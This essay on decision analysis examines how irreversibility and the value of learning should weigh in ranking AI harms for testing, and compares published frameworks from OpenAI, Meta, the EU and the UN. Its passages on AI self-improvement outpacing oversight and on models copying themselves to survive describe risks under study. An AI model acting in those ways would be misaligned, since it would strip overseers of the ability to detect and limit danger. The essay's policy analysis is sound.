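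A commitment to precaution does not require ambiguity aversion either. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Asano offers the worst-case rule as a foundation for this principle. But Kaivanto points out that a single probability distribution that is wide enough also counts as a lack of full certainty, so a regulator can follow the Declaration using ordinary expected values. Because the Declaration says "or", it also covers serious damage that people could later repair.

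A tester who wants to apply ambiguity aversion can do so openly by publishing the range of probabilities for each harm, including correctable ones, along with the best estimate and the rule for handling the range. Readers could then rank the harms using either the best estimates or the rule. If harm A came first only under the worst-case rule, they would know that its ranking depended on ambiguity aversion rather than on what the tester expected to learn.

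## How to avoid counting severity twice

A tester with no aversion to ambiguity can still rank irreversible harms too high by counting the same thing twice. They might add quasi-option value to a calculation that already includes it, or multiply a harm's severity by an irreversibility score when the severity figure already covers every year the harm will last. Both mistakes are easy to miss on a scoring sheet because each column looks sensible by itself.

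### Adding quasi-option value to a plan that includes it

In the shared example, holding back for a perfect test is worth 8.28, assuming the developer will read the result and cancel the release if the model is harmful. Holding back without learning anything would be worth only 1. The other 7.28 is the quasi-option value, which comes from being able to act on the result. Adding it to the 8.28 would count it twice. The total of 15.56 would be meaningless, because even a model that everyone knew to be harmless would bring only 10.

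If a trip takes 50 minutes without a map and 30 minutes with one, the map saves 20 minutes. The 30 minutes already includes that saving, so subtracting it again to get 10 would count it twice.

Environmental economists make this mistake often enough for the OECD chapter to warn against it. They work out a forest's total economic value by adding up everything people value about it, such as its timber, the walks they take there and the knowledge that it exists. Some studies list quasi-option value as one more item. The chapter quotes a textbook co-written by Myrick Freeman, who had challenged Arrow and Fisher in 1984. The textbook calls quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". Even an analyst who knew everyone's preferences perfectly could not estimate it separately and add it to the forest's other benefits.

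A related confusion has entered American law. Livermore explains that the older kind of option value, held by people unsure whether they will ever visit a park, is still a value of using the park. But in 1989 a federal appeals court grouped it with the values people place on things they never use, and some agencies and scholars did the same. An analyst who follows the court could count the same uncertain visit twice, once as use and again as non-use.

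A separate figure for the value of waiting is legitimate when the rest of the calculation ignores learning. Livermore wants the American government to count the value of delay as a cost of leasing the seabed for oil drilling, because the government's analysis treats each lease as a now-or-never choice. Graham-Tomasi (1985) calls the shadow tax described earlier a "quasi-option tax" in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*.

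For a developer that ignores learning, this charge of 7.28 lowers the value of immediate release from 2 to −5.28. That is 6.28 less than the 1 it expects from late release. A developer that allows for learning compares 2 for immediate release with 8.28 for late release and finds the same gap. A developer that applied the charge and also allowed for learning would compare −5.28 with 8.28 and find a gap of 13.56.

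The charge equals quasi-option value only in simple all-or-nothing cases like this one. Graham-Tomasi shows that when the planner can develop any part of the land, the right charge applies to each extra unit of development, whereas quasi-option value describes the plan as a whole. A developer planning a staged release therefore could not simply use 7.28 as the charge.

Double counting does not change the decision when the probability of harm is 0.08, because holding back is already the better choice. But at a probability of 0.01, releasing at once is worth 9 and holding back is worth 8.91. Adding the quasi-option value of 0.91 a second time raises the value of holding back to 9.82, so the developer wrongly delays the release. The correct threshold for testing first is a probability of one in 91, and double counting halves it to one in 182.

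Counting severity twice can also change the order of testing. In the earlier table of four harms, the test for the irreversible harm A was worth 6.28, or 0.79 per staff-week, and the test for the half-correctable harm C was worth 1.34 per staff-week. A tester who added a bonus of 7.28 because A is irreversible would raise the value of A's test to 1.70 per staff-week and put it ahead of C's, even though neither test had changed.

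### A five-year loss and a permanent one

Suppose one harm would cost society 20 a year for five years and then end, while another would cost 3 a year for ever. Without discounting, the first comes to 100. The second has no finite total unless later years count for less, so the tester discounts them at 3 per cent a year:

3/1.03 + 3/1.03² + 3/1.03³ + … = 3/0.03 = 100

The two harms have the same severity, and the second reaches 100 only because it is permanent. If the scoring sheet also has an irreversibility column that doubles the score of permanent harms, the second harm scores 200 and looks twice as bad as the first.

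Doubling the severity can change both the release decision and the testing order. Suppose that each harm has a probability of 0.08 and that withdrawing the model would save nothing in either case. Without a test, the developer would release a model with the first harm, for an expected result of 2. If the second harm's severity is doubled to 200, the expected result of releasing a model with that harm is −6, so the developer would refuse and get 0. A perfect test brings the expected result to 8.28 in both cases. The test is worth 6.28 for each harm, but the doubling makes it appear to be worth 8.28 for the second, about a third more. The tester would therefore test for the second harm first, even if that took a quarter more staff-weeks.

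This comparison discounts only the second harm. If the tester discounts both at 3 per cent, the five-year loss is 91.6, so the permanent loss is about 9 per cent larger. It would be twice as large only at a discount rate of about 1.6 per cent. A tester who thinks later years deserve that much weight should use 1.6 per cent for every harm, because a lower rate also raises the severity of long but temporary harms.

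The multiplier misses those harms. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a loss of 3 a year for a hundred years has a present value of 94.8. Making the loss permanent raises this only to 100, but the irreversibility column would raise the score to 200.

The irrecoverable share, ρ, also multiplies severity, but as a fraction it can only reduce severity or leave it unchanged. Withdrawal is counted twice if the assessor has already allowed for it in the severity figure. Suppose harm C would do damage of 100 if nobody intervened and 50 if the developer withdrew the model halfway. If the assessor writes down 50 and the tester then applies a ρ of 0.5, the test for C seems to be worth 0.68 instead of 2.68. This mistake also favours irreversible harms, because it understates correctable ones.

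### Lost options, serious harms and irreplaceable things

Severity gets counted twice partly because "irreversible" has several meanings. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. The word needs a narrower meaning before it can justify giving a harm extra weight.

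In environmental economics, an act is irreversible if it removes options people could have used to respond to what they learn later. Sunstein thinks irreversibility in this sense supports a premium, whose size depends on the details. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes the premium as the price of freezing the status quo while new information arrives. A tester who calculates the value of a test from ρ has already included this premium.

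Irreversibility can also mean part of what makes a harm serious. Air pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because the ill may recover. Every death is irreversible in this sense, whether an epidemic or a wrong dose of medicine causes it, so irreversibility can't distinguish one fatal harm from another. Any sensible estimate of severity already includes it. If an assessor treats one death as equal to 500 illnesses, that is largely because the dead don't recover. Doubling the figure to 1,000 because death is irreversible counts the same reason twice.

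Irreversibility does not make a harm serious by itself. Sunstein's example is losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but hardly calls for special precautions. He compares this to the American rule for preliminary injunctions, court orders that stop someone from acting until a case is decided. To get one, a plaintiff must show that the threatened harm is serious as well as irreparable.

A harm can be permanent for its victims and still leave the developer with options. Suppose that a model gives bad medical advice, that the resulting deaths amount to a total harm of 100, and that doctors would trace the problem to the model after a tenth of the deaths had occurred. ρ is then 0.1, even though each death is permanent. The test is worth −0.20, as it was for insecure code. If the sheet doubles the severity because deaths are irreversible, the same test seems to be worth 0.60. A tester who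 thinks the deaths deserve more weight should revise the 100 and explain why.

Sunstein takes another meaning of irreversibility from environmental ethics. When a species dies out, people lose something different in kind from money or anything it could buy, and he calls such losses incommensurable. The species is still not infinitely valuable, since people will pay something to save it but not any amount, just as they won't spend without limit to keep a friend. Recognising that a loss is incommensurable may help people understand what is at stake, but it doesn't help them decide whether to multiply a score by two or by ten. Precautions against such a loss can also destroy irreplaceable things.

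More than one of these reasons can apply to the same decision. American federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued in 1989 that a court may need to halt a project that lacks a proper study, because officials become less willing to abandon a project as it nears completion. Sunstein finds two possible grounds for halting it, that the place may be unique and that officials should keep their options open until they have the information. A tester could properly count both by including the place's worth in severity and the lost chance to make an informed decision in the value of the test.

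### Scores that overlap

Governments often score policies on several criteria, and their guidance includes rules against overlap. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, warns that an effect counted under two criteria will probably get too much weight. Appraisals of transport schemes, for example, sometimes list both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved as a result. Readers may want to see both, the manual says, but analysts should remove the overlap before choosing between schemes. A sheet for AI harms could similarly show how long each harm lasts but use only the total loss in the ranking.

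The manual also recommends looking for redundant criteria, which either duplicate another criterion or give every option about the same mark. If every harm on a shortlist could kill people, a yes-or-no column for irreversibility would contain "yes" in every row, and removing it would not change the ranking.

People must also be able to score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others, which analysts call preference independence. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, explains that adding weighted scores is valid only if this condition holds. If people answer "it depends" when asked for a preference, it may not hold. Irreversibility seems to violate the condition, because how much it matters depends on how bad the harm is. A lost wisdom tooth would get full marks for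 irreversibility, and adding those marks to its severity score could rank it above a serious but treatable injury. The guide suggests merging two criteria that depend on each other, which here means using the total loss over time.

Multiplying the scores avoids the problem with the wisdom tooth, because twice a tiny harm is still tiny. But multiplication makes sense only on scales where zero means none, and scores from 1 to 5 seldom work that way. The Government Analysis Function's guide makes the related point that on a scale with an arbitrary starting point, an option with twice the score is not necessarily twice as good.

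The number at which the scales start can even change which harm ranks first. Suppose one harm scores 5 for severity and 1 for irreversibility, for a product of 5, and another scores 2 for each, for a product of 4. If both scales started at 0 instead of 1, each score would be 1 lower, the products would be 0 and 1, and the order would reverse.

The guide also criticises teams that choose weights from the names of the criteria. Safety, for instance, may get a high weight because it sounds important, even if the options are almost equally safe. The guide recommends "swing weighting", in which people weight each criterion by how much the difference between the worst and best option matters. Irreversibility could easily get too much weight in the same way as safety. If ρ ranged only from 0.8 to 1 among the harms on a shortlist, the difference would change the value of a test in the shared example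 by just 1.44.

### Faults in risk matrices

Many organisations rank harms with a risk matrix, a grid that sorts them into bands by probability and severity and gives each cell a rank. Broad bands can put very different harms together. If the top severity band starts at 1,000 deaths, an epidemic that kills 2,000 people gets the same severity score as one that kills 2 million. Adding a higher band would separate them, but multiplying by an irreversibility score would not, because both are irreversible.

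A matrix can also put harms in the wrong order. Suppose it divides probability at 0.5 and severity at 50. A harm that is low on both gets a low rank, and a harm that is high on only one gets a medium rank.

| Harm | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rank in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Medium |
| In between | 0.4 | 40 | 16 | Low |
| Rare and large | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | Medium |

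The harm with by far the largest expected loss gets the lowest rank because the more probable harms in the table are also the less severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains a proof by the risk analyst Tony Cox, reports that ranking harms at random can be better than using the matrix when probability falls as severity rises. AI harms probably follow this pattern to some extent, since models give poor answers every day while disasters are much rarer. A multiplier for irreversibility would not solve the problem, because it might raise the rare, large harm further but would leave the harm with the largest expected loss at the bottom.

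### When severity leaves out later years

Defenders of an irreversibility score can reply that severity estimates are often too low for permanent harms, because assessors may count only the first few years or only the damage that is easy to price. This is a good objection. The size of the error depends on how many years they leave out. The table shows the two losses from the earlier example, discounted at 3 per cent.

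| Years counted | Loss of 20 a year for five years | Permanent loss of 3 a year | Multiplier that would correct the permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.6 | 13.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 91.6 | 25.6 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 91.6 | 52.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 91.6 | 100.0 | 1.0 |

A multiplier of two is about right if the assessor counted only the first 25 years of harm, much too small if they counted only the first five or ten, and much too large if they counted all of it. A tester therefore needs to know how many years the estimate covers to choose the right multiplier, and a tester who knows that can extend the estimate instead. Extending it also corrects the estimate for harms that last for decades before someone repairs them, which an irreversibility score would miss. *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends stating the number of years in each criterion's definition, so that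 scorers can distinguish temporary effects from permanent ones.

Better estimates of ordinary losses may also matter more than any adjustment for irreversibility, as Bulte and his colleagues found for Costa Rica's forests. Some permanent losses are hard to value, but an assessor can at least give a range for them. A multiplier includes the same guess, but readers can't easily see it because the number seems to measure something else.

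Some people may still think that a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one of the same total size. This is an ethical view, so pointing out that the totals are equal does not refute it. A tester who holds it should give permanence a separate weight, explain why, and publish the ranking with and without that weight. They should also check that their definition of severity does not already include permanence. Under some definitions, including the one in the UN's principles on business and human rights, a harm is more severe if it is hard to put right.

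Ethical reasons can favour giving a permanent harm either more or less weight. It falls partly on people not yet born, who have no say in the decision. But Sunstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that it makes no sense for people today to pay for the problems of later generations, who will almost certainly be richer. Someone might also give the five-year harm more weight because they think a loss of 20 a year is much harder to bear than a loss of 3 a year.

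### How to check a scoring sheet

A tester can look for overlap in five steps.

1. Beside each column, write what it measures, in what units and over how many years.
2. Choose one harm and follow each of its consequences across the sheet. If the same deaths raise the scores for severity, irreversibility and difficulty of recovery, those columns probably overlap.
3. Hide the severity column and ask someone to fill in the irreversibility column. If they want to see the severity scores first, merge the two columns.
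4. Imagine two harms with the same probability, total loss and ρ, and equally good tests, where only one harm is permanent. Ask whether it matters which one the team tests first.
5. Remove the irreversibility column and rank the harms again. If the order changes, whoever wants to keep the column should explain what it adds.

The question in the fourth step is adapted from *Multi-criteria analysis*, where a drug company compares two compounds that are identical except that one meets a greater medical need. If the company has no preference, medical need adds nothing to the other criteria. If it prefers that compound, it must value something besides expected profit, such as its mission to improve people's health.

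If the team does not mind which harm it tests first, the irreversibility column is redundant. If it prefers to test the permanent harm first, it should find out why. The team may suspect that the severity estimate leaves out later years, and should then correct the estimate. It may be less sure of the permanent harm's probability, which is a reason to add an ambiguity premium in a separate column. Or it may think that permanence matters in itself, and should then declare an ethical weight.

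The manual says that judgements about double counting can't be fully objective, because they depend on what an organisation values. It also warns against treating every correlation as an overlap. Medical need and profit tend to rise together, but a company may have good reasons to care about both. Similarly, an epidemic may have both a high severity and a high ρ. A tester should use both figures, because severity measures the total damage and ρ measures how much of it the developer would be too late to prevent.

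## How published criteria use irreversibility

Companies and governments have published criteria for deciding which AI harms need attention, and several of these criteria single out irreversible harms. In a scoring sheet, the columns show how irreversibility affects the ranking. Its effect is harder to see in a policy or law, and five questions help to identify it.

1. Which decision does the criterion govern?
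2. What could people learn before they have to decide?
3. Is irreversibility a gate that a harm must pass, one weight among several, or part of severity?
4. Does anything count twice?
5. Do losses from delay count?

Whether irreversibility is a good criterion can depend on the decision it is used for. A company could sensibly use it to choose which dangers to study, but be wrong to use it to choose which test to run next.

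None of the criteria discussed here cites Arrow, Fisher or Henry, or uses the term "option value". Where a criterion agrees with their theory, its drafters may have reached the same conclusion through different reasoning.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which correspond roughly to quantities in the shared example.

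| Criterion | Meaning | Nearest quantity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the harm | A probability of harm above zero |
| Measurable | Evaluations can closely track the potential for the harm | The accuracy of the test |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The size of the harm |
| Net new | Nobody could do it with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI | The part of the probability that is due to AI |
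| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could put it right | The irrecoverable share, ρ |

OpenAI uses these criteria to choose which capabilities to track. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it says that meeting them makes a capability "a priority for us to prepare in advance". The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Every model the framework covers then goes through a set of automated evaluations before release, so the criteria don't set the order of those tests.

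A testing order would be more useful for what OpenAI calls deep dives, which include laboratory studies and attacks by expert testers. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, can request one when it needs more evidence. The five criteria don't help the panel choose between a deep dive on pathogens and one on cyberattacks. Where the framework does set an order, it is based on severity. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations over chemical ones because a biological attack could be worse.

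"Instantaneous" and "irremediable" both point to a high ρ. An instantaneous harm leaves no time to notice it and withdraw the model, and if a harm is irremediable, withdrawal comes too late to stop the rest of the damage.

The match is imperfect because OpenAI's wording leaves out detection. Suppose a harm builds up evenly over 20 months and nobody notices it until the eighteenth. Its ρ is 0.9, and in the shared example a perfect test for it would be worth 5.56, not far below the 6.28 for a fully irreversible harm. Yet it could easily fail the criterion, because nobody feels it immediately and withdrawing the model would have stopped it at any time. A harm with a low ρ could also meet the criterion. If a model helps criminals attack one hospital a week for a year, people feel each attack immediately, so the developer might withdraw the model after the second. OpenAI probably has in mind a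 single event large enough to be severe, which would exclude the hospital case.

OpenAI's framework uses irreversibility as a gate. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts only if it meets all five criteria, of which irreversibility is one. A harm that passes doesn't score higher for being permanent, as it would if irreversibility were a multiplier.

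Gates have a different weakness in that they ignore how far a harm exceeds one criterion when it falls short on another. In the shared example, a perfect test is worth 6.68 for a harm of 200 with a ρ of 0.5, slightly more than the 6.28 for a fully irreversible harm of 100. A gate that excludes harms that are only half irrecoverable would admit only the less valuable of these two tests.

The fifth criterion also partly overlaps with severity. Nobody can remedy thousands of deaths, so a risk that is severe because of deaths will nearly always count as irremediable too. The fifth criterion can then exclude only financial losses and injuries that heal. This overlap doesn't distort the ranking, because the criteria are pass-or-fail and a risk doesn't rank higher for meeting two of them for the same reason.

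Of the five criteria, "measurable" is closest to the reasoning about the value of a test. It excludes cases like harm D, where the harm is as irreversible as any other but the test reveals nothing. The framework also bases its safeguard requirements on the test results. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

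OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and high recall (another name for sensitivity). High precision is hard to achieve when harm is unlikely. The imperfect test for harm A catches 80 per cent of harmful models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, so its precision is only 41 per cent at the usual probability of 0.08. A company that insisted on high precision would discard this test, even though it is worth 4.0.

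The criteria don't mention what users lose by waiting. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group will try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", but gives no way to weigh a lost benefit against a risk. The framework does let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI rigorously confirms the facts, announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. This rule is more cautious than the earlier calculation about rivals, in which a developer would release at once if it thought a rival was likely enough to release.

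### What OpenAI moved or dropped

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It tracked cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. According to the change log in version 2, OpenAI removed persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological threats to a lower tier of "research categories", and abolished the "low" and "medium" risk levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this log is incomplete.

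Requiring a usable test led OpenAI to move threats from nuclear weapons to a research category. OpenAI judges nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe, and gives this as a reason to prioritise research on them. But much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the danger by itself. Option-value reasoning partly supports the move. A harm that nobody can test for should not take up testing time, but if the harm is very large, finding a test for it could be very valuable. The move is therefore defensible only if the research happens.

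Persuasion is a harder case. OpenAI says it removed persuasion because many of the problems need solutions at the level of society and because the risks don't fit the criteria for inclusion. It doesn't say which criterion they fail, though it refers to its definition of severe harm. The obstacle is more likely to be severity, which OpenAI measures in deaths, injuries and dollars, leaving no obvious way to count a corrupted election. The risks probably meet the irreversibility criterion, because if a campaign of fake messages decided an election, nobody could hold the vote again under the original conditions. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that experts were split over the change.

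OpenAI also divided model autonomy into parts. It made self-improvement a tracked category, but made long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive research categories, because it thought the accounts of how these would cause harm were not mature enough. Mowshowitz strongly disliked this change and argued that autonomy was emerging too quickly for a lower tier. The disagreement is partly about timing. If a good test takes a year to develop and the capability may arrive in six months, a company that waits for its ideas to mature risks having no test ready.

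OpenAI's reason for tracking self-improvement is the part of its framework closest to the economists' idea of irreversibility. OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable" because AI research could speed up until the company's oversight could no longer identify new dangers and limit them. The company would then lose the ability to learn and respond. Arrow and Fisher's planner faced a similar loss with the redwoods, because logging them would make later knowledge useless.

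### A second framework in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI describes the document as applying relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory duties. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it.

The new document sets a much lower bar for severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The definition does not depend on whether the harm can be remedied. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after its safeguards, so irreversibility can affect the decision only through the estimate of scale.

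Manipulation appears again in this document, as one of four risk categories. OpenAI says it is still working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand. In the terms used earlier, that is a decision to release and watch. This decision makes sense if no informative test exists, because the developer in the shared example would rather release than refuse even if all of the harm were irrecoverable.

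If a perfect test existed, monitoring would have to catch about 87 per cent of influence campaigns in time to be as good. This figure is based on the usual numbers and on the assumptions that all the damage from a campaign happens on polling day and that monitoring either catches the campaign in time or misses it. Neither framework gives a figure of this kind.

OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This policy may be wise, but it looks more like ambiguity aversion than a concern for the value of learning, since a company could follow it even if it expected no further test results.

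### Astra and the promised revision

In 2026 a model reached the framework's highest level for the first time. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It required the strictest security for work on the model and continued to evaluate it. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one expert assessment, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

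Those 25 days are a real example of learning by waiting. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release, ran more tests, and then restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In the shared example, the only choices after a bad result are release and cancellation. OpenAI could also release the model with stronger safeguards. This third option makes a test more valuable, because users keep most of the benefit even when the result is bad.

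OpenAI disclosed more about the losses from delay than its criteria require. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in training for models intended for release. It says that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. In September the company added that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of these losses with the harm it was trying to prevent.

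Through monitoring, a company can lower ρ rather than just estimate it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A harm that would unfold evenly over ten hours would then have a ρ of about 0.1, below the break-even share of 0.13, but an attack that is over within the hour would still have a ρ of 1.

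The August post also says that OpenAI "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) uses the stronger word "rewrite" in its headline. OpenAI seems not to have published a new version by early December 2026. In September it rated Astra Critical under the April 2025 threshold, and it gave another model the same rating on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Version 2 of the framework had said that OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached that level, but no such update appears in the public record before these ratings.

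The August and September posts don't change the five criteria, but the decisions that need protection have changed. OpenAI now requires stronger safeguards throughout training and testing, because a model can do irreversible damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

A proposal of 30 November goes further. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could change as confidence in safety methods improves. This is similar to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied, where a regulator raises or keeps a cap on a technology depending on what it has learned. OpenAI also acknowledges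 a loss from delay, saying that its pause in training in September hurt it competitively.

### The EU's code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models. Companies that sign the code must assess "systemic" risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they do this for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They begin by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

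An appendix to the chapter lists characteristics that help a company decide which of these risks are systemic. Three are essential, including that the risk is specific to the most capable models. Six others may contribute, but a risk need not have them all. One of the six is that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, and another is that it can outpace attempts to limit it.

OpenAI's single criterion therefore corresponds to two characteristics in the Code, which treats irreversibility as a consideration rather than a requirement. Speed and irreversibility can both raise ρ, so an assessor who counted characteristics might score a sudden epidemic twice for the same reason, that nobody could intervene in time. The Code doesn't tell companies to add up scores, but a company that used its appendix as a scoring sheet would have to watch for this double counting.

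The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, whether or not the harm is irreversible: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The characteristics can add risks to this list but not remove any, and they don't determine which of the four to test first.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. These steps don't include comparing the remaining risk with what people lose while they wait for the model. Option-value reasoning would add that comparison, at least for harms that are easy to correct. The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. That principle is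 a reason for caution when evidence is poor, whether or not anyone learns more later.

Irreversibility also affects how quickly companies must report incidents. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a company has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The gravity of the damage seems to justify the shorter deadline, though a report can't undo an irreversible disruption and can only help prevent another or stop one that is still spreading. Two days into a power failure, engineers may not know whether they can reverse it, and a prompt warning may do the most good when they still can.

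### Article 7 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the law behind the Code, uses irreversibility for a different decision. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry extra legal duties. The Commission must consider eleven factors, including how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome with the available technical means.

The Act adds that no outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. But the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so almost every candidate will get the same answer on this factor. That makes the criterion redundant in the sense used in the British manual on multi-criteria analysis. An unfair loan refusal that a bank could correct in a week would be treated the same as a fatal error in a medical device.

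The Commission also considers how intense the harm could be and whether existing law offers effective redress. Both factors overlap with irreversibility, because a harm that is hard to repair may look worse under each. The Act doesn't say how to combine the factors, so it is impossible to tell how much the overlap matters.

Article 7 is closer to option-value reasoning than OpenAI's criteria or the Code are, in three respects. The Commission must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits, which people could lose if regulation slows a product down. It must also consider whether the use has already caused harm, so it can learn from release. And it can remove a use from the list if the use no longer poses a significant risk, so a mistaken listing does less harm than it would if listings were permanent.

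### Meta's four criteria

OpenAI says its criteria drew in part on Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework. Under Meta's four criteria, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept the last two almost word for word, replaced "catastrophic" with a threshold in deaths and dollars, and added "measurable" as a separate criterion. Meta's plausibility criterion partly covers measurability, since it requires a threat scenario that people can simulate.

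Meta's definition of a catastrophic outcome already includes potentially irreversible harm, so irreversibility appears in two of the four criteria. Both are pass/fail requirements, so the repetition does not give irreversibility extra weight. Converting the criteria into scores and adding them would count it twice.

Meta has a more serious problem because it has published the weights of many of its models. Meta and OpenAI both treat irremediability as a property of the outcome, but ρ also depends on how a company releases the model, and publishing the weights can bring ρ close to 1. OpenAI's framework deals with this partly by requiring a new assessment if the company decides to release weights. Under option-value reasoning, the criterion itself would include the method of release.

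### The UN's principles on business and human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the oldest of these texts and give the most guidance on what to do first. They apply to companies of every kind. Under the commentary on Principle 14, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied. Because severity already includes irremediability, a company that follows the principles shouldn't multiply severity by a separate score for permanence.

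Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe, or those that would become irremediable if the response came late. Principle 14 already uses irremediability to describe how bad a harm is, but this part of Principle 24 is concerned with losing the chance to remedy a harm through delay.

Suppose a company's model has caused two leaks of personal data. In one, criminals have already used everything they took, causing a loss of 100 that nobody can now reduce. In the other, the loss so far is 10, but it will rise to 60 unless customers change their passwords this week. The first leak is more severe, but acting on it saves nothing, while acting on the second saves 50. Under the words about a late response, the company should act on the second leak, and option-value reasoning would lead to the same choice.

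The principle is less helpful for choosing tests. It ranks harms without regard to how probable they are or how accurate a test would be, so an untestable harm like D could come first because of its severity alone. The only loss from delay it includes is the harm that grows while a company fails to respond, which leaves out the loss to patients who go without a useful model during testing.

| Criteria | Decision | What people could learn in time | Role of irreversibility | Anything counted twice? | Losses from delay |
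|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Which capabilities to track | Harm must be measurable | Gate | Overlap with severity, harmless in a gate | Not in the criteria |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Which risks to assess under the law, and whether to accept them | Tests for most risks; monitoring for manipulation | No separate role | No | Not in the definition of risk |
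| EU code of practice | Which risks count as systemic | Results of assessments before release or large training runs | One of six contributing characteristics | Possible overlap with speed | No step for them |
| AI Act, Article 7 | Which uses of AI are high-risk | Evidence of harm already caused | One of eleven factors, with nearly the same answer every time | Possible overlap with intensity and redress | Benefits count, delay itself does not |
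| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Which outcomes to guard against | Results of simulated threat scenarios | Gate | Appears in two criteria, harmless in a gate | Not in the criteria |
| UN Guiding Principles 14 and 24 | Which harms to deal with first | Not covered | Part of severity, and a reason for urgency | Not if the two roles stay separate | Only harm from a late response |
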